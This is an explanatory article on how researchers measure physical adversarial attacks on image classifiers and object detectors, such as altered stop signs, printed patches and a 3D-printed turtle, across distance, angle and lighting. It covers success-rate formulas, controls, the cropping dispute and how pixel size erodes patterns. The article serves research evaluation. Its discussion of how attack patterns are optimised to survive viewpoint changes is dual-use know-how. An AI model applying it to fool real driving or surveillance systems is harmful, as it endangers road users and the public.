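# Testing physical adversarial objects across viewpoints, distances and lighting

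## What does a sweep test of a physical adversarial object measure?

A physical adversarial object is a real thing, such as a sign, a shirt or a painted model, with a surface pattern that makes an image-recognition model make mistakes on photographs of it. The pattern can cover the whole object or be an adversarial patch, a printed piece attached to part of an object or a scene. The standard example is a stop sign from *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017). Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues stuck black and white strips that looked like graffiti on a real sign, and a road-sign model labelled photographs of it "Speed Limit 45".

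*Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes digital attackers, who edit the pixels of the image, from physical attackers, who change only the object. A physical attacker's pattern therefore has to work after printing and across different distances, viewing angles and lighting conditions. One successful photograph is weak evidence that it does, so researchers run sweeps. They photograph the object from a series of fixed positions while varying distance, angle or light over a stated range, run the model on the photographs and count the errors.

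### What counts as a success

The count depends on the kind of model. A classifier gives one label to a whole image, usually a close crop in which the sign fills most of the frame. A detector takes the full street scene, draws a box round each object and gives it a label and a confidence score. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, explain why detectors are harder to attack. They worked on YOLO v2, which divides the image into a 19-by-19 grid and proposes five boxes for each grid square, 1,805 in all. An attacker only has to change a classifier's label for a sign that is always in the frame, but with YOLO v2 the attacker has to keep the stop-sign score low in every box, wherever the sign appears in the image.

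A disappearance attack makes a detector miss the object. It succeeds when no box scores above the detection threshold, which the tester chooses. YOLO v2's default threshold is 25%, but the 2018 paper also mentions experiments at 10%. If the best stop-sign box in a photograph scores 15%, the attack succeeds at the default threshold and fails at 10%.

A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong label the attacker chose, so the success rate also depends a good deal on whether a test counts other wrong labels. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) 3D-printed a turtle patterned to be classified as "rifle" and a baseball patterned to be classified as "espresso", then photographed each 100 times from a variety of viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs and gave it another wrong label in 16. It labelled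 the baseball an espresso in 59 and gave it another wrong label in 31. Counting every wrong label therefore raises the success rate from 82% to 98% for the turtle and from 59% to 90% for the baseball.

The attack success rate is commonly calculated as the share of all test photographs in which the model errs as intended (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*). A sweep needs a clean control, a photograph of the unaltered object from the same position, because models also fail on ordinary objects when the view is bad. Eykholt and colleagues' 2017 formula counts a position only if the classifier correctly labels the clean photograph from that position.

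Unless a clean object is tested under the same conditions, a success rate can mostly reflect the detector's failure at long distances. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, recorded video along a road from 45 m to 4 m before a stop sign and calculated detection rates for nine distance bands. YOLO v2's miss rate for a sign carrying an adversarial pattern averaged 71.2% over the nine bands, which they report as the attack's overall success rate. But YOLO v2 never detected the clean sign beyond 20 m either, and its average miss rate for that sign was about 66%. Within 10 m, where the detector always found the clean sign, the pattern hid the sign in 42% of frames between 4 and 5 m and in 10% of frames between 5 and 10 m.

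*AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) addresses this problem with "attack gain", which is the success rate with the patch minus the model's failure rate on the clean object under the same conditions. For the stop sign above, the attack gain would be about 5 percentage points.

Comparing a patched object with a clean photograph doesn't isolate the effect of the printed pattern, because any sheet of paper covers part of the object. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) tested patches against person detectors and included two controls, a blank black screen and a patch of random noise. In their digital tests, the noise patch lowered YOLO v2's average precision, a standard accuracy measure, from 100% to 92%. Their best adversarial patch lowered it to 16%, so covering part of the person accounts for only a little of the effect.

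### The coordinates

A camera's view of a stop sign can be described relative to a line that runs straight out from the middle of the sign, at right angles to its face. Distance is how far the camera is from the sign. Azimuth is the camera's horizontal angle from the line, so it is 0° when the camera is head-on and 90° when it sees the sign edge-on. Elevation is the vertical angle, which is negative when the camera is below the line, as it would be on a car's bumper. Roll is the camera's rotation about its own line of sight, which turns the sign in the image without changing the camera's position. Light is usually given as a single number, the illuminance or amount of light falling on the surface, in lux, although its direction and colour can matter too.

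Yuan and Zhang use a longer list, with nine entries, that does not include light. They add the camera's pointing direction, which changes where the sign appears in the frame. This makes no difference to a classifier working on a centred crop, but it can affect a detector. They also add zoom, which, together with distance, sets the number of pixels on target, meaning the sign's width or height in the image.

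Papers do not all measure angle the same way. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), a study with volunteers who wore printed patches, defines viewing angle as the angle between the direction the wearer's body faces and the camera's optical axis, the line along which the lens points. This angle matches azimuth only when the camera points straight at the wearer, because panning the camera changes it even if the wearer and camera stay in place.

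### A function and some samples from it

With coordinates in hand, success becomes a function of conditions. Yuan and Zhang write θ for one complete set of conditions, and S(θ) for the outcome: 1 if the model errs as intended in a photograph taken under those conditions, 0 if it does not. The object stays fixed throughout. Its operational envelope is then the set of conditions under which it works:

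E = {θ ∈ Θ : S(θ) = 1}

Here Θ is the whole range of conditions under consideration. The definition allows an envelope to be narrow, lopsided or full of holes.

Nobody can photograph the object at every θ, so a sweep tests selected cells. Each cell is one combination of conditions, such as 10 feet, 15 degrees and indoor light, and the researcher takes one or more photographs in each. Repeats help because camera noise and small placement errors can change the result in a borderline case, so in practice a cell has a rate rather than a simple 0 or 1. The volunteer study used 20 trials for each pairing of distance and angle, which gives rates in steps of 5 percentage points.

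The number of combinations in a sweep grows quickly with each condition varied. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), which compares ways to protect detectors, tested 30 patches at five light levels, distances of 3, 6 and 9 m, and angles from −90° to 90°. The test used 540 frames, or 18 per patch. Five light levels and three distances make 15 combinations, so 18 frames are too few to cover each one at even two angles.

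The headline figure of a sweep is an average over the cells the researchers chose. If they compute it over all the photographs at once, it is a pooled success rate. Yuan and Zhang photographed seven objects with printed patches, three of them road signs, and got a pooled rate of 45%. In photographs taken from under a metre away, the rate was 63% nearly head-on and 0.2% at more than 45° from head-on.

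The size of a pattern's envelope depends partly on how its maker optimised it. A pattern optimised for a single image tends to fail once the camera moves. The usual solution is Expectation over Transformation, which Athalye and colleagues introduced. The attacker chooses a distribution T of simulated changes in rotation, distance, lighting, camera noise and printing error. At each step, the attacker draws a new batch of these changes and adjusts the pattern x′ to raise the average log-probability of the target label y across the batch, E[log P(y | t(x′))] for t drawn from T, minus a penalty for straying too far from the object's original look. Wider distributions generally need more visible changes to the object. The views used in the optimisation are the pattern's design views. Athalye and colleagues also defined success over T, as the probability that a view drawn from it yields the target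 label, so a high score on that measure is evidence only about the views the attacker planned for.

### Fixed camera or moving car

Instead of running a sweep, researchers can film from a moving camera. In driving research, this usually means recording with a phone or camera in a car as it approaches the sign, then running the model on the frames. A drive is closer to real use, but it covers only one path through the possible distances and angles. If a sign faces straight down the road and stands 3 m to the side of the camera's path, the azimuth is about 6° at 30 m short of the sign and about 31° at 5 m short. Distance and angle change together, so a failure in any one frame could be due to either. In a sweep, the researcher can hold the distance at 5 m and change only the angle. Some moving tests also follow an unrealistic path. Wang and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier researchers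 filmed while heading directly at the sign and rotated it to imitate other angles, whereas real stop signs stand at the roadside.

A fixed camera also makes the test easier to repeat. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), the researchers drove at about 7 km/h towards a pedestrian who held either a patch or a blank sheet of paper. They kept to the same road and time window, but warned that background, weather, light and the exact positions of car and pedestrian could still differ between the baseline and attack recordings. With a tripod, the clean and attacked photographs can be taken from the same spot, minutes apart.

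Bagley and colleagues keep the scene more constant than most. They use life-size cardboard cut-outs of celebrities in place of people and show the patches on a screen, in a laboratory with controlled lighting, so that nothing else moves when they change the patch. They repeat the test from 2 to 9 m, up to 45° to either side and up to 20° above and below. The need for stationary tests is stricter in *SwitchPatch* (2025), because its pattern has different effects under different colours of projected light and the researchers needed to compare the colours on the same frame. They used a moving vehicle only to study distance, driving the same route once without coloured light, once with green and once with orange.

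A test with a fixed camera doesn't measure whether an attack keeps working over time. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested sign-hiding attacks on four commercial car models and found that once the cars' software detects a sign, it commonly stores it until the car has dealt with it, for instance by driving past. To hide the sign, an attack therefore has to succeed at every moment when a detection could occur. If an attack worked in 90% of frames and the frames were independent, which they are not quite, it would have about a 12% chance of hiding the sign for 20 frames in a row. In the tests on cars, 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack, source model and car had no effect at all, and the overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Storage probably explains only part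 of the low success rate, since the attack patterns came from other models and not from the cars' own software.

Researchers can also combine the two kinds of test. Wang and colleagues fed their 2023 detection rates for each distance band into a driving simulator, which removed the stop sign from the detector's output with the matching probability. The simulated car never ran the sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph, even with the pattern that scored 71.2%. Most of that 71.2% came from distances at which the detector also missed an ordinary sign, which makes the result less surprising.

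### No common procedure

Researchers have not agreed on how to run either kind of test. Eykholt and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they knew of no standardised method, and proposed one that starts with tests from fixed positions, followed by a drive. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision*, reviewed 69 papers and still found no unified process or criterion, which makes published results hard to reproduce. They also objected that most physical tests are stationary. In use, an object moves in and out of the frame, and its size in the picture and its background keep changing. Photographs from one spot miss these changes. They want a complete test procedure that includes motion, and suggest using simulators to make weather and light repeatable.

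Later papers make similar complaints. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) write that protocols "remain uneven" and that hiding a person in one frame may achieve little if the system recovers that person's identity over time. Bagley and colleagues also call physical evaluation "often conducted unsystematically", but they want more controlled conditions. They argue that success rates over video frames do not allow a fair comparison between patches, because pose, clothing, scene and light are so hard to control at the same time. They propose a laboratory test with a screen and a cardboard cutout of a celebrity, which is very unlike a busy street.

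## How did the first fixed-position protocol work, and what did it show?

Many later tests of road signs copy the test procedure that Eykholt and colleagues published in 2017 and presented at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2018. Their algorithm, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), computes a pattern for a real object, and they needed to check whether the pattern still worked when the viewpoint changed. They tested it on two small road-sign classifiers of their own. LISA-CNN sorts 17 common US signs and labels 91% of its test images correctly. GTSRB-CNN was trained on German road-sign data, but the researchers replaced the German stop signs with US ones because they had no German stop sign to photograph. Its accuracy is 95.7%.

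### The procedure

Eykholt and colleagues varied distance and angle because these change fastest for a camera in a moving car and affect how much detail each image holds. They also expected a car to classify a sign by a vote over several frames before acting on it, so a pattern that worked from only one spot would have little effect.

The researcher places the camera at a chosen distance and angle and photographs the clean sign, then photographs the altered sign from the same distance and angle. The camera's height stays roughly constant. Repeating this at every position gives a set of matched pairs. The researchers cropped each photograph to the sign by hand, and the classifier received the crop as a 32-by-32-pixel image. They then calculated:

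success rate = Σ 1{f(A(c)) = y\* and f(c) = y} / Σ 1{f(c) = y}

Here c is the clean photograph from one position, A(c) is the photograph of the altered sign from the same position, and f is the classifier. The true label is y and the attacker's chosen label is y\*. 1{...} equals 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise, and both sums run over all positions.

The formula counts only the positions where the classifier reads the clean sign correctly, which can change the success rate when it misreads some clean signs. Suppose it reads the clean sign correctly from 12 of 15 positions, and the altered sign gets the target label at 9 of those 12 and also at the other 3. A plain count gives 12 out of 15, or 80%, while the formula gives 9 out of 12, or 75%. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) used the same rule for signs photographed from 28 angles, because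 its classifier misread even clean signs at some extreme angles.

Other researchers have handled the bad positions differently. In *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), the formula for sign-hiding attacks counts a success only where the detector finds the clean sign, but divides by the total number of frames. In the example above, that would give 9 out of 15, or 60%. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero (2020), in *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples*, use the same subtraction as Yuan and Zhang's attack gain, averaged over all conditions, so their score can go below zero. In one set-up, with a vase close behind a sheet of Plexiglas, YOLO v2 never found the bare vase but found it in all 500 frames once they stuck a plain white square on the sheet. Subtraction gives that condition −1, whereas Eykholt and colleagues' formula would leave it out.

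In the LISA-CNN tests the choice made no difference, because the classifier read the clean sign correctly at every position. There were 15 positions:

| Distance | Angles |
|---|---|
| 5 ft | 0°, 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° |
| 10 ft | 0°, 15°, 30° |
| 15 ft | 0°, 15° |
| 20 ft | 0°, 15° |
| 25, 30 and 40 ft | 0° only |

With one reported result per position, each position is worth 6.67 percentage points.

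Eykholt and colleagues did not control the ambient light, which ranged from indoor lighting to daylight. Differences in results between positions could therefore be partly due to lighting.

### The results

The researchers covered a whole stop sign with a full-size poster of one, subtly patterned to look faded. On a Right Turn warning sign, they let the pattern change only the arrow. They also put stickers on a real stop sign, either imitating "LOVE" and "HATE" graffiti or forming abstract black and white strips, which they called camouflage art. They then ran a drive-by test on some of the signs, filming from a car that started about 250 feet away and drove at up to 20 mph. The classifier labelled a hand-cropped version of every tenth frame.

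| Altered sign | Classifier | Target label | Fixed positions | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, poster | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 15 of 15 (100%) | 100% |
| Right Turn, arrow only | LISA-CNN | Stop | 11 of 15 (73.33%) | not reported |
| Stop, graffiti stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 10 of 15 (66.67%) | not reported |
| Stop, art stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 15 of 15 (100%) | 84.8% |
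| Stop, art stickers | GTSRB-CNN | Speed Limit 80 | 12 of 15 (80%) | 87.5% |

These rates count only images classified as the target label, but LISA-CNN never classified the Right Turn sign correctly. At the four positions where it missed the target label, it output Yield or Added Lane. Eykholt and colleagues suspected that warning signs look so alike that a small change is enough to cause a misclassification. The graffiti stickers did worse, missing the target label at five positions, four of them at 5 feet. The researchers thought the stickers might not have lined up well with the regions the algorithm had chosen.

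Some successes in this count were very narrow. For the art stickers, LISA-CNN at 5 feet and 45° gave Speed Limit 45 a confidence of 0.37 and Stop 0.31. For the Right Turn sign at 5 feet and 30°, the target label and Yield both scored 0.13 after rounding. A second photograph from the same spot might well have given a different result. The poster results were less marginal, with an average confidence of about 81% in the target label.

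The researchers also tested the method on a microwave and a coffee mug, putting stickers on both and using Inception-v3, a general-purpose image classifier. They shortened the distances because these objects are smaller than a road sign. They tested the microwave at ten positions between 2 and 20 feet, at 0° and 15° (only 0° at the two longest distances), and the classifier labeled it a phone at nine of them. They tested the mug at 14 positions between 8 and 32 inches, at 0° and 15°. The classifier labeled it a cash machine at ten positions and gave other incorrect labels at the remaining four.

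The distances did not shrink in proportion to object size, though. At its furthest position, the mug was about 7 times its own height from the camera, compared with 16 times for the stop sign at 40 feet and 25 times for the microwave at 20 feet. The mug's 71.4% and the microwave's 90% therefore come from quite different tests, with the mug at the easier range.

An independent group later repeated the art-sticker attack. In *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers* (2021), researchers bought six road signs and altered each one towards 15 different target labels, for 90 altered signs in total. LISA-CNN gave the target label to 95.6% of them and the correct label to none. This is good evidence that the classifier has the weakness and that the result doesn't depend on one particular stop sign. It is little evidence about viewpoint, because the group photographed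 the altered signs only from the front, although it photographed the clean signs at 11 angles from −50° to 50°.

### The objection about cropping

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran two ordinary detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the photographs and videos from an early version of the paper. They had already found it hard to make a printed sign that fooled a detector. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions of the image that may hold an object and then classifies each region. Both detectors found the stop sign in every altered example pictured in the paper, and in the videos they found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. The size of the sign in the image made more difference than the stickers. Both detectors did worse on small signs, and YOLO stopped detecting them at larger sizes than Faster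 R-CNN did. Lu and colleagues published no counts because, they wrote, the effects were "so strong that there is no point in significance testing".

Their explanation was the cropping. A stop sign at 5 feet is eight times as wide in the photograph as the same sign at 40 feet, but after cropping and resizing, both are about 32 pixels wide. Distance can then affect the result mainly through lost detail, and little may be lost. If a phone takes pictures 4,000 pixels wide with a 65° field of view, a stop sign at 40 feet is about 200 pixels wide, several times more than the classifier uses. Resizing also removes much of the effect of angle. A sign seen from 60° to the side looks half as wide as it does from the front, and stretching the crop to a square undoes that. Some perspective distortion and any change in the light remain. So 15 positions that look well spread on a floor plan may give the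 classifier rather similar images.

Lu and colleagues correctly inferred this, although the version they read didn't describe the cropping. In the CVPR version, Eykholt and colleagues explain that they controlled the crop of every image by hand so that the test images would match the clean ones they had given to RP2. This kept the test close to the views the pattern was designed for.

A detector gets no such help, because it has to place its own box, and it does so roughly. The usual measure of a box's accuracy is intersection over union, the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Detection benchmarks commonly accept a score of 0.5, which a box of the right size can reach even if it is shifted sideways by a third of the sign's width. Lu and colleagues argued that a pattern would have to work despite such shifts, and that the original experiments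 had not tested this. They also pointed out that each YOLO prediction draws on at least 64 by 64 pixels, four times as many as the classifiers received, so an attacker has more of the image to overcome.

They also had a more theoretical doubt. If a pattern fools a classifier over a whole range of distances and angles, the classifier's mistakes must line up across all those views, and they found it hard to see why training would produce mistakes like that. They preferred the simpler explanation that cropping had removed most of the variation.

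This doubt seems weaker than the others. An attacker who optimises over many views only has to find one pattern that causes mistakes across those views, even if patterns in general do not. Lu's group itself later accepted that the 3D-printed turtle made by Athalye and colleagues fooled classifiers from different angles, though at a roughly fixed distance. The crop also left some variation between views, since the graffiti stickers worked at ten positions and failed at five.

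Lu and colleagues did not claim that detectors were immune. Their claim was that nobody had yet shown a physical object that fooled one.

### The replies

Eykholt and colleagues repeated the art-sticker test with a looser crop, placed pseudo-randomly so that most or all of the sign was in the image. The targeted success rate fell from 100% to 70% on LISA-CNN and from 80% to 60% on GTSRB-CNN. When any wrong label counted as a success, the rates were 90% and 100%. The careful crop had therefore raised the targeted rate by 20 to 30 points, but the attack did not depend on it entirely. The test addresses only part of the objection, since the looser crop still removed the surrounding scene and the classifiers were the same.

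*GRAPHITE* (2020) extended the protocol by using a detector, YOLOv3 (a later version of YOLO), to crop the signs from the photographs. It tested its own sticker attack on a retrained version of the German-data classifier and reused 14 of the 15 positions, leaving out 5 feet at 60°. Two altered stop signs were each photographed five times at every position in each of three light settings, for a total of 420 photographs. The targeted success rate was between 85.7% and 100% in every setting, and the classifier read the clean sign correctly at least 95.7% of the time.

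Using YOLOv3's boxes is a better answer than the pseudo-random crop, because they included a real detector's errors. It also supports Lu and colleagues' main finding, since the procedure worked only because YOLOv3 could still detect the altered stop sign. In a system that uses one model to find signs and another to classify them, stickers like these would threaten the second model's classification.

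### Patterns that did fool detectors

Lu's own group produced the first printed signs to fool a detector, two months after their objection. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) optimised stop-sign patterns over frames from videos filmed while approaching a sign. They printed three of the patterns and drove past them, with an ordinary stop sign nearby as a control. Two patterns did very little. Faster R-CNN found the first in 121 of 185 frames, a slightly higher share than for the ordinary sign (109 of 187). Only the third, a far more extreme pattern, clearly worked. The detector found it in 78 of 209 frames and the ordinary sign in 151 of 205.

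Most of that difference came from frames with trees in the background, where Faster R-CNN found the extreme sign in 13 of 77 frames and the ordinary sign in 71 of 77. Against the sky, it found them in 65 of 132 and 80 of 128 frames, respectively. The researchers suspected that poor contrast with the tree was the cause. The ordinary sign, which served as the control, was also smaller, at 20 inches across rather than 30. This made it harder to detect and probably made the attack look weaker than it was. When the researchers confined the pattern to one region of the sign, as a sticker would, the attack worked only occasionally.

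In the same month, *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) presented stickers that hid a stop sign from YOLO v2 until the camera was close. The paper included pictures and a video but no success rates.

Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) were the first to test one of these attacks at the 15 positions, in *ShapeShifter*. They changed only the red part of a printed stop sign, optimised the change with Expectation over Transformation, and photographed the sign indoors. Faster R-CNN received the full, uncropped photos. A sign meant to be detected as a person got that label at 13 of the 15 positions (87%), and the detector found nothing at one of the other two. A sign meant to be detected as a sports ball got that label at only 6 positions (40%), but the detector called it a cake at another 8, so both signs went unrecognised as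 stop signs at 14 positions.

All three of their strong patterns, including one with no chosen target, failed at 5 feet and 60°. The researchers attributed this to the optimisation, which had not simulated that kind of slant. Less conspicuous versions did much worse, and the weaker "person" sign worked at 2 of the 15 positions.

Chen and colleagues then drove towards the strong signs in a parking lot, with a real stop sign alongside. Faster R-CNN found the real sign in every frame. It recognised the "person" sign as a stop sign in 1 frame out of 405 and never recognised the other two as stop signs. This counters the claim that no such object existed, at least for one detector whose inner workings the attacker knows. The patterns transferred poorly. Another version of Faster R-CNN, built on a different image-processing network, found the stop sign in all 15 indoor photographs of the "person"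 sign.

Later in 2018, Eykholt and colleagues published a full attack on YOLO v2. In their first attempts, a pattern stopped working when the sign moved to another part of the image, roughly as Lu and colleagues had predicted. They fixed this by randomly placing and rotating the sign at each step of the optimisation. They also penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, because pixelated patterns lost their effect at longer distances.

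They filmed the approach from 30 feet until the sign left the picture, rather than returning to the 15 positions. YOLO v2 missed the stop sign in 85.6% of frames indoors and 72.5% outdoors with a full poster, and in 85.0% and 63.5% with two stickers. On the same videos, Faster R-CNN, which the attack had not targeted, missed the poster in 40.2% of outdoor frames and the stickers in 18.9%. They reported no miss rate for a clean sign filmed the same way, although the original protocol had emphasized that control. Some frames at the end of each video show only part of the sign, and a detector might miss a clean sign there too.

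### Who was right

Lu and colleagues were right that the 2017 patterns, which fooled the classifiers, did not hide the sign from a standard detector. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues accepted that the variations they had simulated for classifiers were not enough for detectors. The 100% figures are success rates against a small classifier given a well-centred crop, not a detector, and results with the looser crop show that part of that success came from the centring.

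The broader suspicion that a detector's rough boxes might rule out such patterns altogether lasted only a few months, until some patterns worked. Most of these were larger and more conspicuous than the 2017 stickers, and few worked well on detectors they were not made for.

Eykholt and colleagues had shown that a printed pattern can still fool a classifier when photographed from moderately different viewpoints, and the dispute did not overturn that result. Their sweep could not measure the effect of distance well, because cropping removed most of it before the images reached the classifier. The effect is visible when images are not cropped. *AdROD* (2026), a paper on a defence, tested a more recent patch outdoors on an undefended detector. The patch had no effect from 20 to 12 m, succeeded in 78% of cases from 12 to 8 m and in all cases from 8 to 4 m, but in only 46% at closer range.

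Researchers still run the cropped version of the test. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested altered signs printed on A4 paper, photographed from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m at 0° and 15° to either side, and cropped for classifiers including GTSRB-CNN. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested a Speed Limit 35 sign with two printed bars made using RP2 itself, photographed from four distances between 76 cm and 4.58 m. Four ordinary classifiers labelled the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and in 12 of 16 with the paper's defence added. The 16 cases come from only four photographs, and the longest distance is about 15 feet, compared with 40 feet in the 2017 sweep.

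## How do distance and angle change what the model sees?

In the 2017 sweep, the researchers cropped and resized the photographs, so the classifier received every sign at the same size. A detector processes the whole photograph, so the size of the sign depends on where the camera is. That size largely determines how much of a printed pattern's detail remains in the image.

### Pixels on target

Light from the left and right edges of a sign passes through the lens and lands at two points on the sensor. The triangle in front of the lens has the same shape as the triangle behind it, so doubling the distance halves the width of the sign in the image. In pixels:

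width in pixels = f × w / d

Here w is the object's real width and d is its distance from the camera, in the same unit. The focal length f, in pixels, expresses how much the camera magnifies. It follows from the width of the image, W, and the camera's horizontal field of view:

f = (W / 2) / tan(field of view / 2)

A camera that takes pictures 1,920 pixels wide with a 60° field of view has a focal length of f = 960 / tan 30°, or about 1,663 pixels.

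*MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), the US Federal Highway Administration's manual of road signs, requires stop signs on ordinary roads with one lane in each direction to be at least 30 inches (76 cm) wide. With a focal length of 1,663 pixels, such a sign at 5 feet (1.524 m) is 1,663 × 0.76 / 1.524, or about 829 pixels wide. Many detectors first shrink the photograph, often to 640 pixels wide, which divides every size in a 1,920-pixel-wide photograph by three.

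| Distance | Sign width in the full photograph | Sign width after shrinking | Strip of sign that one pixel covers after shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ft | 829 pixels | 276 pixels | 0.27 cm |
| 10 ft | 415 pixels | 138 pixels | 0.55 cm |
| 20 ft | 207 pixels | 69 pixels | 1.1 cm |
| 40 ft | 104 pixels | 35 pixels | 2.2 cm |
| 100 ft | 41 pixels | 14 pixels | 5.5 cm |
| 250 ft | 17 pixels | 5 or 6 pixels | 14 cm |

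Eykholt and colleagues began their drive-by videos at about 250 feet. At that distance, the shrunken sign would be five or six pixels wide with this camera, too few to show the word STOP and barely enough to show an octagon.

A distance in feet means little without a description of the camera. If the same camera had a 30° field of view, the sign at 40 feet would be 223 pixels wide instead of 104. The object's size also matters. FHWA requires 36-inch stop signs on multi-lane roads, and these appear 20% wider in the image than 30-inch signs at the same distance.

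When the camera moves to the side, the sign looks narrower but keeps its height, so the formula gains a cosine:

width in pixels = f × w × cos(azimuth) / d

A sign looks narrower as the camera moves to the side, slowly at first. It keeps 97% of its apparent width at 15°, 87% at 30°, 71% at 45° and 50% at 60°. Viewing it from above or below reduces its apparent height in the same way.

The cosine rule is an approximation that works when the object is small compared with its distance from the camera. Close up, perspective also distorts the shape. At 5 feet and 60°, the nearer edge of a stop sign looks about 55% taller than the farther edge, and the sign is about 435 pixels wide rather than the 415 given by the cosine rule. At 40 feet and 60°, the two edges differ by only about 6%. All three of Chen and colleagues' strong patterns failed at 5 feet and 60°.

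### How distance erases a pattern

A pixel records one colour, roughly the average of the light from the part of the sign it covers. Suppose an attacker prints black and white stripes, each 1 cm wide. At 5 feet, one pixel of the shrunken image covers 0.27 cm, so each stripe is three or four pixels wide and shows clearly. At 40 feet, one pixel covers 2.2 cm, more than the width of a black stripe and a white stripe together. Every pixel is then about 45% to 55% white, so the stripes turn into plain grey. Similarly, a fine mixture of red and blue dots turns purple.

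Bagley and colleagues call this colour mixing. It happens in the camera and again when software shrinks the photograph, and both steps weaken a pattern that depends on fine detail. Yuan and Zhang also found that zooming out, which leaves fewer pixels on the patch, lowers the attack's success rate.

Camera makers blur fine detail on purpose to prevent moiré patterns, the false coarse stripes that a sensor would record if it sampled fine stripes without averaging them. Cheng, Hu and colleagues explain this in *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024. Cameras usually have a filter that blurs the light slightly before it reaches the sensor, and each element of the sensor then averages the light that lands on it.

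An attacker can respond by making the pattern coarser. Bagley and colleagues do this with superpixels, which are clusters of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. At every optimisation step, an algorithm regroups the patch into clusters and gives each one a single colour. Averaging neighbouring pixels then changes little except at the cluster edges.

In digital tests, patches with fewer than about 1,000 clusters did not work well. The effect rose steeply at around 1,000 and did not improve with more, so a patch seems to need some detail but not a great deal. The timing of the clustering also matters. The reference patch, made with an older method that does not use clusters, lowered YOLO v2's average precision to 25%. Clustering a finished patch gave 31%, a weaker attack. Two patches clustered during optimisation gave 22% and 16%.

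### Why a pattern can have a preferred distance

Lost detail may not be the only effect of distance, because at least one pattern seemed to work better from farther away than close up. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) reported this case in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, a few months before they raised the objection about cropping.

They photographed stop signs from a car and cropped 100 of the photographs to show only the sign. They altered each crop by three methods so that YOLO would miss it: one large change, many small changes, and a slower search for the smallest change that works. They used the same three methods on another 30 signs to fool a road-sign classifier. None of these methods simulated changes of view. They then printed the clean and altered signs on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 m and 1.5 m. They ran YOLO on all these photographs,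 including those of signs altered to fool the classifier.

By the formula, a print that fills the 21 cm width of an A4 sheet takes up as many pixels at 0.5 m and 1.5 m as a 76 cm sign does at about 1.8 m and 5.4 m. The test therefore covers only the equivalent of short distances on a road.

| Printed signs | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m | Detection relative to clean signs |
|---|---|---|---|
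| Clean (100 signs) | 65% | 28% | |
| Many small changes, made against YOLO | 29% | 27% | 45%, then 96% |
| Clean (30 signs) | 67% | 30% | |
| One large change, made against the classifier | 47% | 7% | 70%, then 23% |

The rise from 45% to 96% happened because YOLO's detection of the clean signs fell by more than half when the camera moved back. It detected the altered signs about equally often at both distances. The pattern lowered detection by 36 percentage points at 0.5 m but by only 1 point at 1.5 m, and the other two methods against YOLO also had no effect at 1.5 m. This is decent evidence that these patterns needed a close camera to work.

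The evidence that a pattern can work better at the longer distance is weaker. The attack looks stronger at 1.5 m by the relative rate, which fell from 70% to 23%. But the pattern lowered detection by nearly the same amount at both distances, 20 points at 0.5 m and 23 points at 1.5 m, a difference of one sign out of 30. The other two methods against the classifier did not do better at 1.5 m by either measure.

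Lu and colleagues suggested that the patterns made against the classifier were generally coarser and so remained visible from farther away. They concluded that existing patterns worked only in "carefully chosen situations" and that carmakers might not need to worry about them in many real circumstances. Five months later, they printed a sign that did fool a detector, which overturned their broader conclusion but not their point about distance.

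A fine pattern fails far away because the camera can't record its detail, but a pattern can also fail at close range, where the camera records all of it. One reason for the close-range failure is that the filters in a neural network respond to shapes of a certain size in pixels. A blob that is 10 pixels wide at the distance the attacker planned for is 20 pixels wide at half that distance, and different filters may respond to it.

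Detectors also treat large and small objects differently. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Seeing isn't Believing* that YOLOv3 searches for objects at three scales and needs to find an object at only one of them to detect it. As a camera approaches a sign, the sign moves from the scale for small objects to the scale for large ones, and a pattern that fools the network at one scale may not fool it at the next.

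The distance at which an attack works best also depends on the attack's goal. Zhao and colleagues made stickers that hide a stop sign from YOLOv3 and posters that make it detect a stop sign where there is none. They filmed both while moving through 5 m bands of distance at four angles. The stickers worked better from farther away, succeeding in 70% of frames between 10 and 15 m and in 89% between 20 and 25 m. The posters worked better close up. On a cloudy day, they succeeded in over 98% of frames between 5 and 10 m at every angle, and the rate generally fell with distance.

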